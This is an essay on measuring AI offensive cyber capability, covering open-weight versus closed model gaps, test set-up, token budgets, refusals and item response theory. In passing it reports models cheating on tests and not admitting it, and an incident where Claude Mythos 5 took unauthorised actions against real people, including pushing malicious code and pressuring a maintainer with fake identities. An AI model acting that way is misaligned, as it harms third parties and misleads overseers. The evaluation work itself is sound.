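The same post distinguishes a backward-looking measure of the gap from a forward-looking one. AISI's July figure is the first kind, measuring how long ago closed models had reached the level of GLM-5.2. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. The two figures agree only if both kinds of model improve steadily, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made unusually large gains. AISI said that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models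 would soon match them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, compared the two models on three ranges harder than The Last Ones. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI used Mythos 5 to represent the frontier of closed models in June, although it was no longer Anthropic's best model.

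*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for both models on three tests. In Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 20 steps, while Mythos 5 completed it in two and averaged 19. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro completed it once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both models failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

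The release dates are about four and a half months apart, which is within the July range. The gap is at least a week longer if counted from the publication of the weights, when attackers could first run the model privately. The gap has therefore stayed roughly the same since July, but the open-weight models are now much more capable. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

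Models described as "comparable" here could still differ substantially. With three successes against two in ten attempts each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 26 percentage points in favour of Mythos 5 to about 43 in favour of K3.1 Pro. Zero Energy adds little evidence, because two models that both fail every time could still be far apart in capability. AISI also disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran K3.1 Pro as released, which probably mattered little because K3.1 Pro refused nothing. AISI did not compare the two models on exploit development, where the gap could be quite different.

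### Why the gap depends on the test

GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on narrow tasks and nearly 7 months behind on The Last Ones range. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which was enough to change its closest match from a model released in February to one released the previous November. As with any stall in a long attack, the cause could be a missing skill or poor planning, and small differences in reliability may have contributed.

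Steps are also a rough unit for matching models. TechInformed notes that the later steps of The Last Ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Two models that stop at the same hard step will look equally strong even if one was much closer to passing it. AISI has only a few ranges, and it treats the longer gap measured on them as weaker evidence than the gap measured on narrow tasks.

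Converting score differences into months also makes the gap between open-weight and closed models vary from test to test. The gap in months is roughly the difference in scores divided by the number of points closed models gain per month on that test. If an open-weight model is 10 points behind, the gap is five months on a test where closed models gain 2 points a month, and ten months on a test where they gain 1.

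Training data may also matter. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts but never exploited any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choosing. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could explain this gap. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would give a model trained on them few examples of exploit development. This explanation would fit the results, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

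Estimates from other groups differ for similar reasons. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several cyber benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a gap of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Testers planning around a gap should use the estimate from the test closest to the attack in question.

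### Small models and the AISLE dispute

Small models cost little, and an attacker or defender can run some of them on a single computer. After Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, the security firm AISLE argued in April 2026 that small models could already do much of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, asked eight cheap models to assess the faulty function from one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

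All eight models found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost 11 cents per million tokens, but the eight also included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. Only GPT-OSS-120B fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. It failed a simple exercise in recognising safe code, though, which the smaller GPT-OSS-20B passed. Fort concluded that no single model is best at cybersecurity.

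Critics objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion of the post, compares this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in the haystack. Mythos Preview had found the flaw in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, without being given the function. The kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code.

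The models also raised many false alarms. Fort gave six of them both the faulty function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, as a program that always answered "faulty" would have done, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. If one function in a thousand were faulty, models with the same error rates would raise about 666 false alarms for every real flaw they found. The true number would probably be lower, because a repaired function looks more like a faulty one than most code does.

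Fort answered in *System Over Model* with a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine every file in turn and then recheck its findings. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs. Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel code, and hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real flaws, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them.

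This answers much of the first objection. Cheap models can find real flaws without being pointed to the right function if someone builds a suitable scaffold and checks the results. They still miss many flaws, however. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

None of this shows that small models can exploit the flaws they find. Fort asked them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody ran those plans. Mythos Preview also stood out most at exploitation. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence put it about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that rely heavily on exploitation, and found its advantage in discovering flaws less clear. AISLE could therefore be largely right about finding flaws even if Anthropic is right about exploiting them.

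AISLE sells a system that works with many different models, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Anthropic gains if customers believe the opposite. AISLE has also used its FreeBSD discoveries to argue that defenders do not need expensive models. It published its transcripts, so others can check the counts, but its choice of tasks deserves the same suspicion as any vendor's.

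Tests of the ability to find flaws should include at least one small model. Otherwise, an ability that is common and cheap to use could look rare. The tests should also include safe code and require the model to find the flaw in a realistic amount of code.

### One name, several strengths

In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the first version completed it in three of ten. This difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement much more likely.

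An update to a public model can change its score substantially. In CAISI's comparison, the original DeepSeek R1 scored 16.7% on Cybench and a later version, R1-0528, scored 35.5%.

Developers also deliberately make versions of a model with different cyber abilities. Moonshot filtered cyber-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor.

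Which version to test depends on the question. Testing the filtered model measures the capability people can download today. Testing the unfiltered model gives a better idea of what Moonshot can build, and perhaps of what someone could recover by training the released model on cyber data. AISI compared the filtered model with Mythos 5, so the unfiltered model may be less than four and a half months behind the frontier.

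OpenAI, by contrast, has launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, testing only the general-purpose version could understate what approved users can do.

### Anchor models

An anchor model is an older model that the tester runs again alongside the new ones. Without one, a tester who has changed the tasks, tools or budget since the last round can't tell how much of a rise in scores comes from better models. If the anchor's score also rises, the test has probably become easier or the scaffold has improved.

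A good anchor succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, since a model that always fails might score zero both before and after a change in the test. Anchors also have to remain available, so at least one should be an open-weight model, because a tester can keep a copy indefinitely, while the provider of a closed model can alter or retire it.

### Six models on a limited budget

Suppose a tester in December 2026 wants to know what AI attackers could do to a small company's network, how much of that capability is available to anyone, and how much capability has changed since the start of the year. Testing six models would answer these questions reasonably well.

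| Model | Reason to include it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Strongest closed model on AISI's ranges | Evidence that AI can break into a hardened network |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed frontier of June 2026, from a second developer | The match for K3.1 Pro, and so the open-weight gap |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anchor from February 2026 | The link to results from before the jumps of spring 2026 |
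| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Strongest open-weight model on AISI's ranges | What attackers can do beyond any developer's control |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight anchor on the same base as K3.1 Pro | The effect of further training, and an anchor nobody can withdraw |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cheap small model | The tasks that need hardly any money or skill |

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in the later stages of training. Testing both therefore shows how much a developer can change without building a new base model.

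The published costs give a rough budget. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost about $850 with Opus 4.6. Solving Zero Energy ten times with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700 at its median cost per solution, and K3.1 Pro's successful runs on the Doing Life ranges cost around $42 each. GPT-OSS-120B would cost at most $19 per 100 million tokens at the prices Fort lists. It would probably make little progress on a range, so the tester should give it narrow tasks and code to review instead.

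If the tester cannot get Astra or Mythos 5 with safeguards disabled, the public versions are still worth testing, but their scores are only a lower bound on what the models can do. If Mythos 5 is unavailable altogether, GPT-5.6 Sol from July is a reasonable substitute.

A different question would call for different models. A software maker worried about flaws in its own product should replace K3.1 Pro with GLM-5.3, which did especially well at finding such flaws, and Kimi K3 with a second small model. If the budget covers only four models, a tester interested in present risks can drop the two anchors, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3. A tester interested in the trend should drop GPT-OSS-120B instead of Opus 4.6.

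## Testing every model under comparable conditions

If every model gets the same scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts, differences in the scores come mostly from the models. But a scaffold that suits one model may handicap another, so identical settings can understate what some models can do. Tuning the settings to each model brings the scores closer to each model's best, but the scores then also depend on the tester's effort and knowledge of each model.

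Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the set-up might matter. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more generous set-up, in which the model used OpenAI's own scaffold and web access and could run up to 64 sub-agents. Experts supervised it but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. The targets differed, so the set-up may not explain the whole difference in results, but the model could clearly do more than Irregular's tests showed.

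### A common score and a tuned score

Testers should report both kinds of score. The common score, from identical settings, is better for ranking models and following a trend. The tuned score is better for deciding whether a model crosses a danger threshold. A tester can produce both as follows:

1. Write one protocol and run every model under it.
2. Set aside some tasks for development, and give each model the same tuning allowance, such as three days of staff time and $2,000 of model use.
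3. Freeze each tuned configuration and run it on tasks that played no part in the tuning.
4. Publish both scores, the allowance and a list of the changes.

Suppose Model A scores 30% under the common protocol and 48% after tuning, while Model B scores 50% and 56%. B's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, which suggests that the common scaffold suited B better. The common scores alone would exaggerate B's lead, but readers need them alongside the tuned scores to see that three days of tuning raised A's score by 18 points.

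Step 3 uses separate tasks so that luck in choosing a scaffold doesn't inflate the score. If three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 30% and the tester tries each one ten times, the best of the three will score about 42% on average. Irregular reported GPT-5.6 Sol's FrontierCyber results for its strongest-performing scaffold. Such a score comes closer to a model's best performance, but it can be inflated in this way unless the tester picks the scaffold on one set of attempts and scores it on another.

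Even a common protocol can't make every test condition identical. In their tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and OpenAI's at "high", and it is unclear whether the two are equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can get out of the models.

### How much a larger token budget adds

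In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested how larger budgets affected models' performance on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's loop. AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the main expense was running many tasks several times.

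The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In symbols, the score at a budget of B tokens is roughly

S(B) = a + b log<sub>2</sub> B,

where b is the gain from each doubling. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on cyber ranges. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would bring the average to about 15.6. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would add about 1.7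 steps, and the next 1.7 would require another 100 million tokens per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five later models had levelled off on this range by 100 million tokens, while the other three were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score. On 71 narrow tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

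Extra tokens help less in some other fields. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on general tasks and found that longer attempts eventually stopped helping. It left out methods that compress the record of an attempt, as AISI's scaffold does, so its finding may not conflict with AISI's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit.

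The same post reports that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that take a person a minute require thousands of tokens from a model, hour-long tasks require millions, and week-long tasks require billions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

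If the scaffold records how many tokens a model had used when it succeeded, one set of attempts capped at 50 million tokens also gives the success rate at 2.5 million, 10 million or any other smaller cap. This works only if the model would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. A model that can see its remaining budget might pace itself differently.

The tester can judge whether the budget is large enough by looking at the end of the resulting curve. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If it rises faster, the tester should describe the score as a lower bound.

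### Why a low cap can hide progress

If newer models gain more from each doubling, a low cap makes them look closer to older ones than they are. The difference between two models is

S<sub>new</sub>(B) − S<sub>old</sub>(B) = (a<sub>new</sub> − a<sub>old</sub>) + (b<sub>new</sub> − b<sub>old</sub>) log<sub>2</sub> B,

which grows with B whenever b<sub>new</sub> is larger than b<sub>old</sub>. In the invented example below, the older model gains 3 percentage points per doubling and the newer one gains 7.

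| Token budget | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10 million | 26% | 44% | 18 points |
| 40 million | 32% | 58% | 26 points |

Capping every attempt at 2.5 million tokens would have treated the models identically, but it would have hidden more than half of the difference between them that was visible at 40 million tokens.

A low token cap can also exaggerate the difference between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve cyber tasks with fewer tokens and also solve harder ones. For example, an older and a newer model might both solve a task with 50 million tokens, while only the newer one can solve it with 2.5 million. Overall, though, the low cap understated the difference in AISI's data, where the estimated trend for frontier models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer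 models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Token budgets are also hard to compare between studies because studies count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count every token equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives output tokens twice the weight of new input tokens, and cached input (text the model has already processed) one-tenth the weight of new input, to reflect what each kind costs. For an attempt that uses 40 million cached tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 250,000 output tokens, the equal count is 40.75 million, while the weighted count is 5 million if a new input token counts as one.

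### Number of attempts and feedback

Every model should get the same planned number of attempts. Stopping at the first success saves money but inflates the estimated success rate. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, dividing one success by the number of attempts would give about 40% on average. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves money more safely, but testers should still publish the stopping rule and the number of attempts.

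Every model should also get the same feedback. McFadyen and colleagues found that further tries at Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raised models' scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. The feedback in AISI's cyber tests seems realistic, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

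### Refusals and disabled safeguards

A refusal normally counts as a failure, so a cautious model can look less capable than a compliant one. Testers can correct for this in three ways.

A developer can switch off a model's safeguards for testing. Irregular, for instance, tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's cyber safeguards. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do this, and models from developers that refuse will look weaker in the comparison.

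The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. This training can affect performance too, so a helpful-only score is not necessarily an upper bound on what the model can do. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, for example, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

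If neither option is available, the tester can leave refused questions out of the score. On a biology test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI divided the number of correct answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse, the model refused about 24% of the test. The adjusted score is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, which might be harder than the rest.

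Adjusting for refusals works poorly for long attacks. If a model refuses at step 20 of 32, nobody knows how far it would have got, and dropping the attempt discards evidence that it could complete the first 19 steps. For cyber ranges, it is better to disable the safeguards and report how many refusals remain.

### Published solutions and cheating

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench's known browser flaws, but OpenAI believes contamination, the model's exposure to published flaws in training, may have inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

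Contamination can distort a comparison even when every model gets the same tasks. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text, so they may have already seen a flaw published in 2025 that is new to an older model. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory can't explain its whole lead. Testers comparing several models should report a separate score for tasks published after the latest of the models' training cutoffs.

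Cheating during a test causes a similar problem. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. How the tester scores these attempts can affect the result more than anything else in the set-up. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Testers should choose one scoring rule before looking at the results, apply it to every model and show how the scores change under the alternatives.

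### Internet access

Internet access lets a model download tools and read documentation, as a human attacker would, but also look up solutions and reach real systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in late July 2026 that AISI ran with open internet access and the models' cyber safeguards disabled. In 10 of 122 attempts, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

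AISI disclosed the incident in August. Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges.

Restricting internet access makes new scores harder to compare with older ones. If open access mainly helped models get useful tools, new scores will be too low by comparison and progress will look slower than it is. This effect may be small if testers install the usual tools in advance. Some older scores may also have been too high because models found hints or solutions online.

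A tester who removes internet access from a test can measure the effect by rerunning an anchor model without it. Suppose the anchor scored 40% with access and scores 34% without it, with everything else unchanged. A new model that scores 60% without access is 26 points ahead of the anchor, but comparing it with the anchor's old score would show a lead of only 20. The tester shouldn't add six points to estimate the new model's score with access, because a stronger model might gain more or less from the internet than the anchor did. Running two anchors of different strength would show whether the effect differs between them.

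As a compromise, testers can route internet traffic through a system that restricts and records it, as *Agent in a Bottle* did. They can then see which attempts relied on outside material. Recording alone would not have prevented AISI's incident, so the system also has to block access to real targets.

### Infrastructure failures

An attempt can fail because a server crashes, a connection times out or a tester makes a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every attempt in which a single response from the model took more than 90 minutes, so these timeouts did not count as failures. Testers should decide in advance which faults make an attempt invalid. A server outage should, but an attempt in which the model breaks its own machine should still count, because an attacker using the model would face the same problem.

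Random faults interrupt more of a slow model's attempts. If faults occur once every 200 hours on average, they will interrupt about 19% of attempts that last 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, and about 7% of attempts that last 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median. Counting interrupted attempts as failures would make GPT-6 Astra look less reliable for reasons unrelated to its skill. Discarding them is fairer, but it removes more of the long attempts, which may also be the ones where the model was performing poorly. It is best to repeat the interrupted attempts and publish how many there were.

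In part of the evaluation that led to AISI's incident, an error in the prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Such errors are hard to notice because a model might fail the task by correctly following the instructions. Reading a sample of failed attempts from every model is a good way to catch them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on FrontierCyber

Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 9.6%. When it later tested GPT-6 Astra, it gave Sol's score as 34 of 226, or 15.0%. Irregular compared the two models on the same snapshot (a fixed version of the challenges, software and scoring rules) but did not explain why Sol's score changed.

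The addition of 29 challenges to the benchmark is unlikely to explain this on its own. If the original 197 challenges and Sol's results on them had stayed the same, Sol must have solved 15 of the 29 new challenges (52%) after solving fewer than 10% of the originals, so the new ones would have had to be much easier.

The original challenges may also have become easier, because their difficulty changes as people discover, publish and repair flaws in the software. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that testing one model in June and another in September does not give comparable results, even on the same snapshot.

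A newer version of Sol or a better scaffold could also have raised the score. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions. But a general improvement in either should also have raised Sol's scores on Irregular's other tests, and those scores fell. Its average on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, went from 28% to 27%, and its scores on the three groups of narrow tasks fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. A change in internet access is also an unlikely cause, because Irregular ran the later tests without public internet access, which would probably have lowered the score if it had any effect.

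The best explanation is therefore that the FrontierCyber challenges changed, because new ones were added, their difficulty drifted, or both. It is still possible that a scaffold improvement helped only on FrontierCyber.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%. That is almost four times Sol's original score, but only about two and a half times Sol's score in the later comparison. GPT-6 Astra was much stronger either way, but using the original score would have exaggerated the improvement, and a smaller apparent improvement could have come entirely from changes to the test. Testers should therefore rerun the anchor on the current task set at the same time as the new model, rather than rely on an old score, even if the benchmark has kept its name.

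### Expected cost per success

Models with very different prices are hard to compare by success rate alone. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is

c / p.

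Suppose Model A costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while Model B costs $400 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Model A's expected cost per success is $5 / 0.01 = $500, and Model B's is $400 / 0.4 = $1,000, so Model A is cheaper per success despite its much lower success rate. In one of Irregular's tests, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts at a cryptography challenge, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224.

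The average cost c must include failed attempts, which often cost more than successful ones because the model keeps going until it reaches the token limit. AISI and Irregular found that a very low limit makes successes rare and expensive, while a very high one wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest in between, and testers should look for that point before calling an attack expensive.

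The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **Attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.** If a model solves one task every time and 99 others never, its average success rate is 1%, but paying for more attempts at the other 99 will not help. Testers should calculate the cost for each task separately.
- **Failure costs only money.** A failed attempt against a real company might alert its defenders or close the way in. An attacker who can try only once would prefer Model B, despite its higher cost per success.
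- **The attacker has the same set-up and prices as the tester.** A skilled group may do better, and a beginner who can't build the scaffold will do worse. Prices also change, so testers should publish token counts as well as dollar amounts.

The expected cost is an average, and many attackers would pay more. With Model A, an attacker has a 37% chance of spending $500 on 100 attempts that all fail. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes 299 attempts, or $1,495.

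The estimate can also be very imprecise. If the 1% came from one success in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The cost per success could then be from about $90 to $20,000.

If a model never succeeds, its cost per success, c / p, can't be estimated, but the amount spent gives a lower bound. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on p is at most about 3/n, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. A model that failed throughout $10,000 of attempts probably costs more than $3,300 per success in that configuration. After only $30 of failed attempts, the lower bound would be about $10. Irregular therefore recommends publishing the amount spent on every unsolved task.

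### Improvement after the evaluation

The common score and the tuned score both describe a model on the day of the test. Users can improve an agent afterwards, and attackers have a strong incentive to. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could achieve with a small computing budget and no outside help. They improved an agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. A gain of that size would raise a 50% success rate to at least 70%.

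The gain may be quite different on long attacks or with newer models, so testers shouldn't add 40% to every score. But the result means that a model just below a danger threshold at release may later cross it. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if better methods appear, testers should leave a larger margin below the threshold for such models and include a small amount of further training in the tuning allowance. They should also retest the strongest open-weight model when better scaffolds appear.

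## Placing models and tasks on a common scale

Even under identical conditions, a model's percentage score depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the strength of the model. CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the capabilities graded by ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored lower on ExploitBench than on CTF-Archive, so the gap doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is worse at developing exploits than at capture-the-flag.

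Equal gains in percentage points can also remove different shares of a model's failures. A rise in success rate from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes about nine in ten.

A percentage also describes only the tasks in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluators can estimate each task's difficulty as well as each model's performance. The trade site Executive Gov explains that this approach distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over all similar questions, since the two may differ and need separate calculations.

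### The item response formula

Item response theory is a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. For AI tests, the students are models (strictly, configurations) and the questions are tasks. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model completes a task is

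P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where:

- θ is the model's **ability**;
- b is the task's **difficulty**, on the same scale as ability;
- a is the task's **discrimination**, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a = 1, a model one unit above the task has a 73% chance and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. If a = 2, the same two models have chances of 88% and 12%, so the task separates them better.

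Long attacks tend to have high discrimination. In the 32-step chain described earlier, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 98% multiplies the odds of completing one step (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 5, and the odds of completing the whole chain by about 31. On a logarithmic scale, the second increase is about twice the first, so the chain's discrimination, a, is about twice that of a single step.

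The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination. It is simpler and needs less data, but it can't represent this difference between short and long tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose three models took one or both of two tasks, with enough attempts that chance hardly matters.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
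| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Models A and C have the same score, but on different tasks. With a = 1, the formula rearranges to

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)),

so each success rate gives the distance between a model and a task:

1. The scale has no natural zero, so set the difficulty of Task 1 to 0.
2. Model A succeeds at Task 1 half the time, so its ability is also 0.
3. Model B succeeds at Task 1 with odds of 4 to 1, so its ability is ln 4, or 1.39.
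4. Model B succeeds at Task 2 with odds of 1 to 4, so Task 2 is 1.39 units above Model B, at 2.77.
5. Model C succeeds at Task 2 half the time, so its ability is 2.77.

On this estimate, Model C would complete Task 1 in 94% of attempts and Model A would complete Task 2 in 6%. A tester can check both predictions by running the missing tests.

The comparison between A and C depends on Model B, the only model that attempted both tasks. If Model B had made ten attempts at Task 1 and succeeded in eight, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 44% to 97%, and that uncertainty would carry over to the distance between A and C. The comparison is more precise when several models have attempted both tasks. With real data, the success rates never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable,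 known as the maximum-likelihood estimates.

### Why difficulty needs models on both sides of a task

One model's results aren't enough to determine both a task's difficulty and its discrimination. A 20% success rate is consistent with a difficulty 1.39 units above the model's ability and a discrimination of a = 1, or 0.69 units above it and a = 2. Results from a second model of different strength can distinguish between these possibilities if both models' abilities have already been estimated from other tasks. A third model's results can then provide a test of whether the formula fits.

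The models also need to include some that usually complete the task and others that usually don't. Suppose the strongest model tested has an ability of 2 and fails a task ten times. With a = 1, the chance of ten failures depends on the task's difficulty as follows.

| Difficulty of the task | Chance of success per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 12% | 28% |
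| 6 | 1.8% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the task has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, because the harder the task is assumed to be, the more probable those failures become. Ten failures put the model's success rate below about 26% with 95% confidence, which places the task at least 1.05 units above the model. The failures set no upper bound on difficulty, so the next model might solve the task easily or never.

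Conversely, a task's estimated difficulty falls without limit when every model always completes it. A model that fails every task or completes every task likewise has no finite ability estimate.

As long as no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, the results set no upper bound on the tasks' difficulty, so their position on the scale could not be calculated. AISI later measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. If the tasks were equally difficult and had a discrimination parameter of *a* = 1, that rate would place their difficulty about one unit below the model's ability.

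*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, had each AI agent attempt 250 tasks four times and used a Rasch model to place agents and tasks on one scale. The agents ranked in the same order as by plain success rate, as they must when every agent takes every task equally often. The model placed 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent, which means the agent would probably fail them more often than it succeeded. The benchmark's chart uses hollow circles for tasks that every agent always or never solved, which is good practice because their positions are much less certain.

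### What priors add

A prior is an assumption the tester makes about task difficulties before seeing the results, usually that they follow a bell curve. It makes extreme difficulties less plausible, so even a task that no model solved gets a finite difficulty estimate.

The model with an ability of 2 failed the task ten times. If the prior for the task's difficulty is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is about 2.9. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 4.9. A new model with an ability of 4 would have a 75% chance of completing the task under the narrower prior and a 30% chance under the wider one. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

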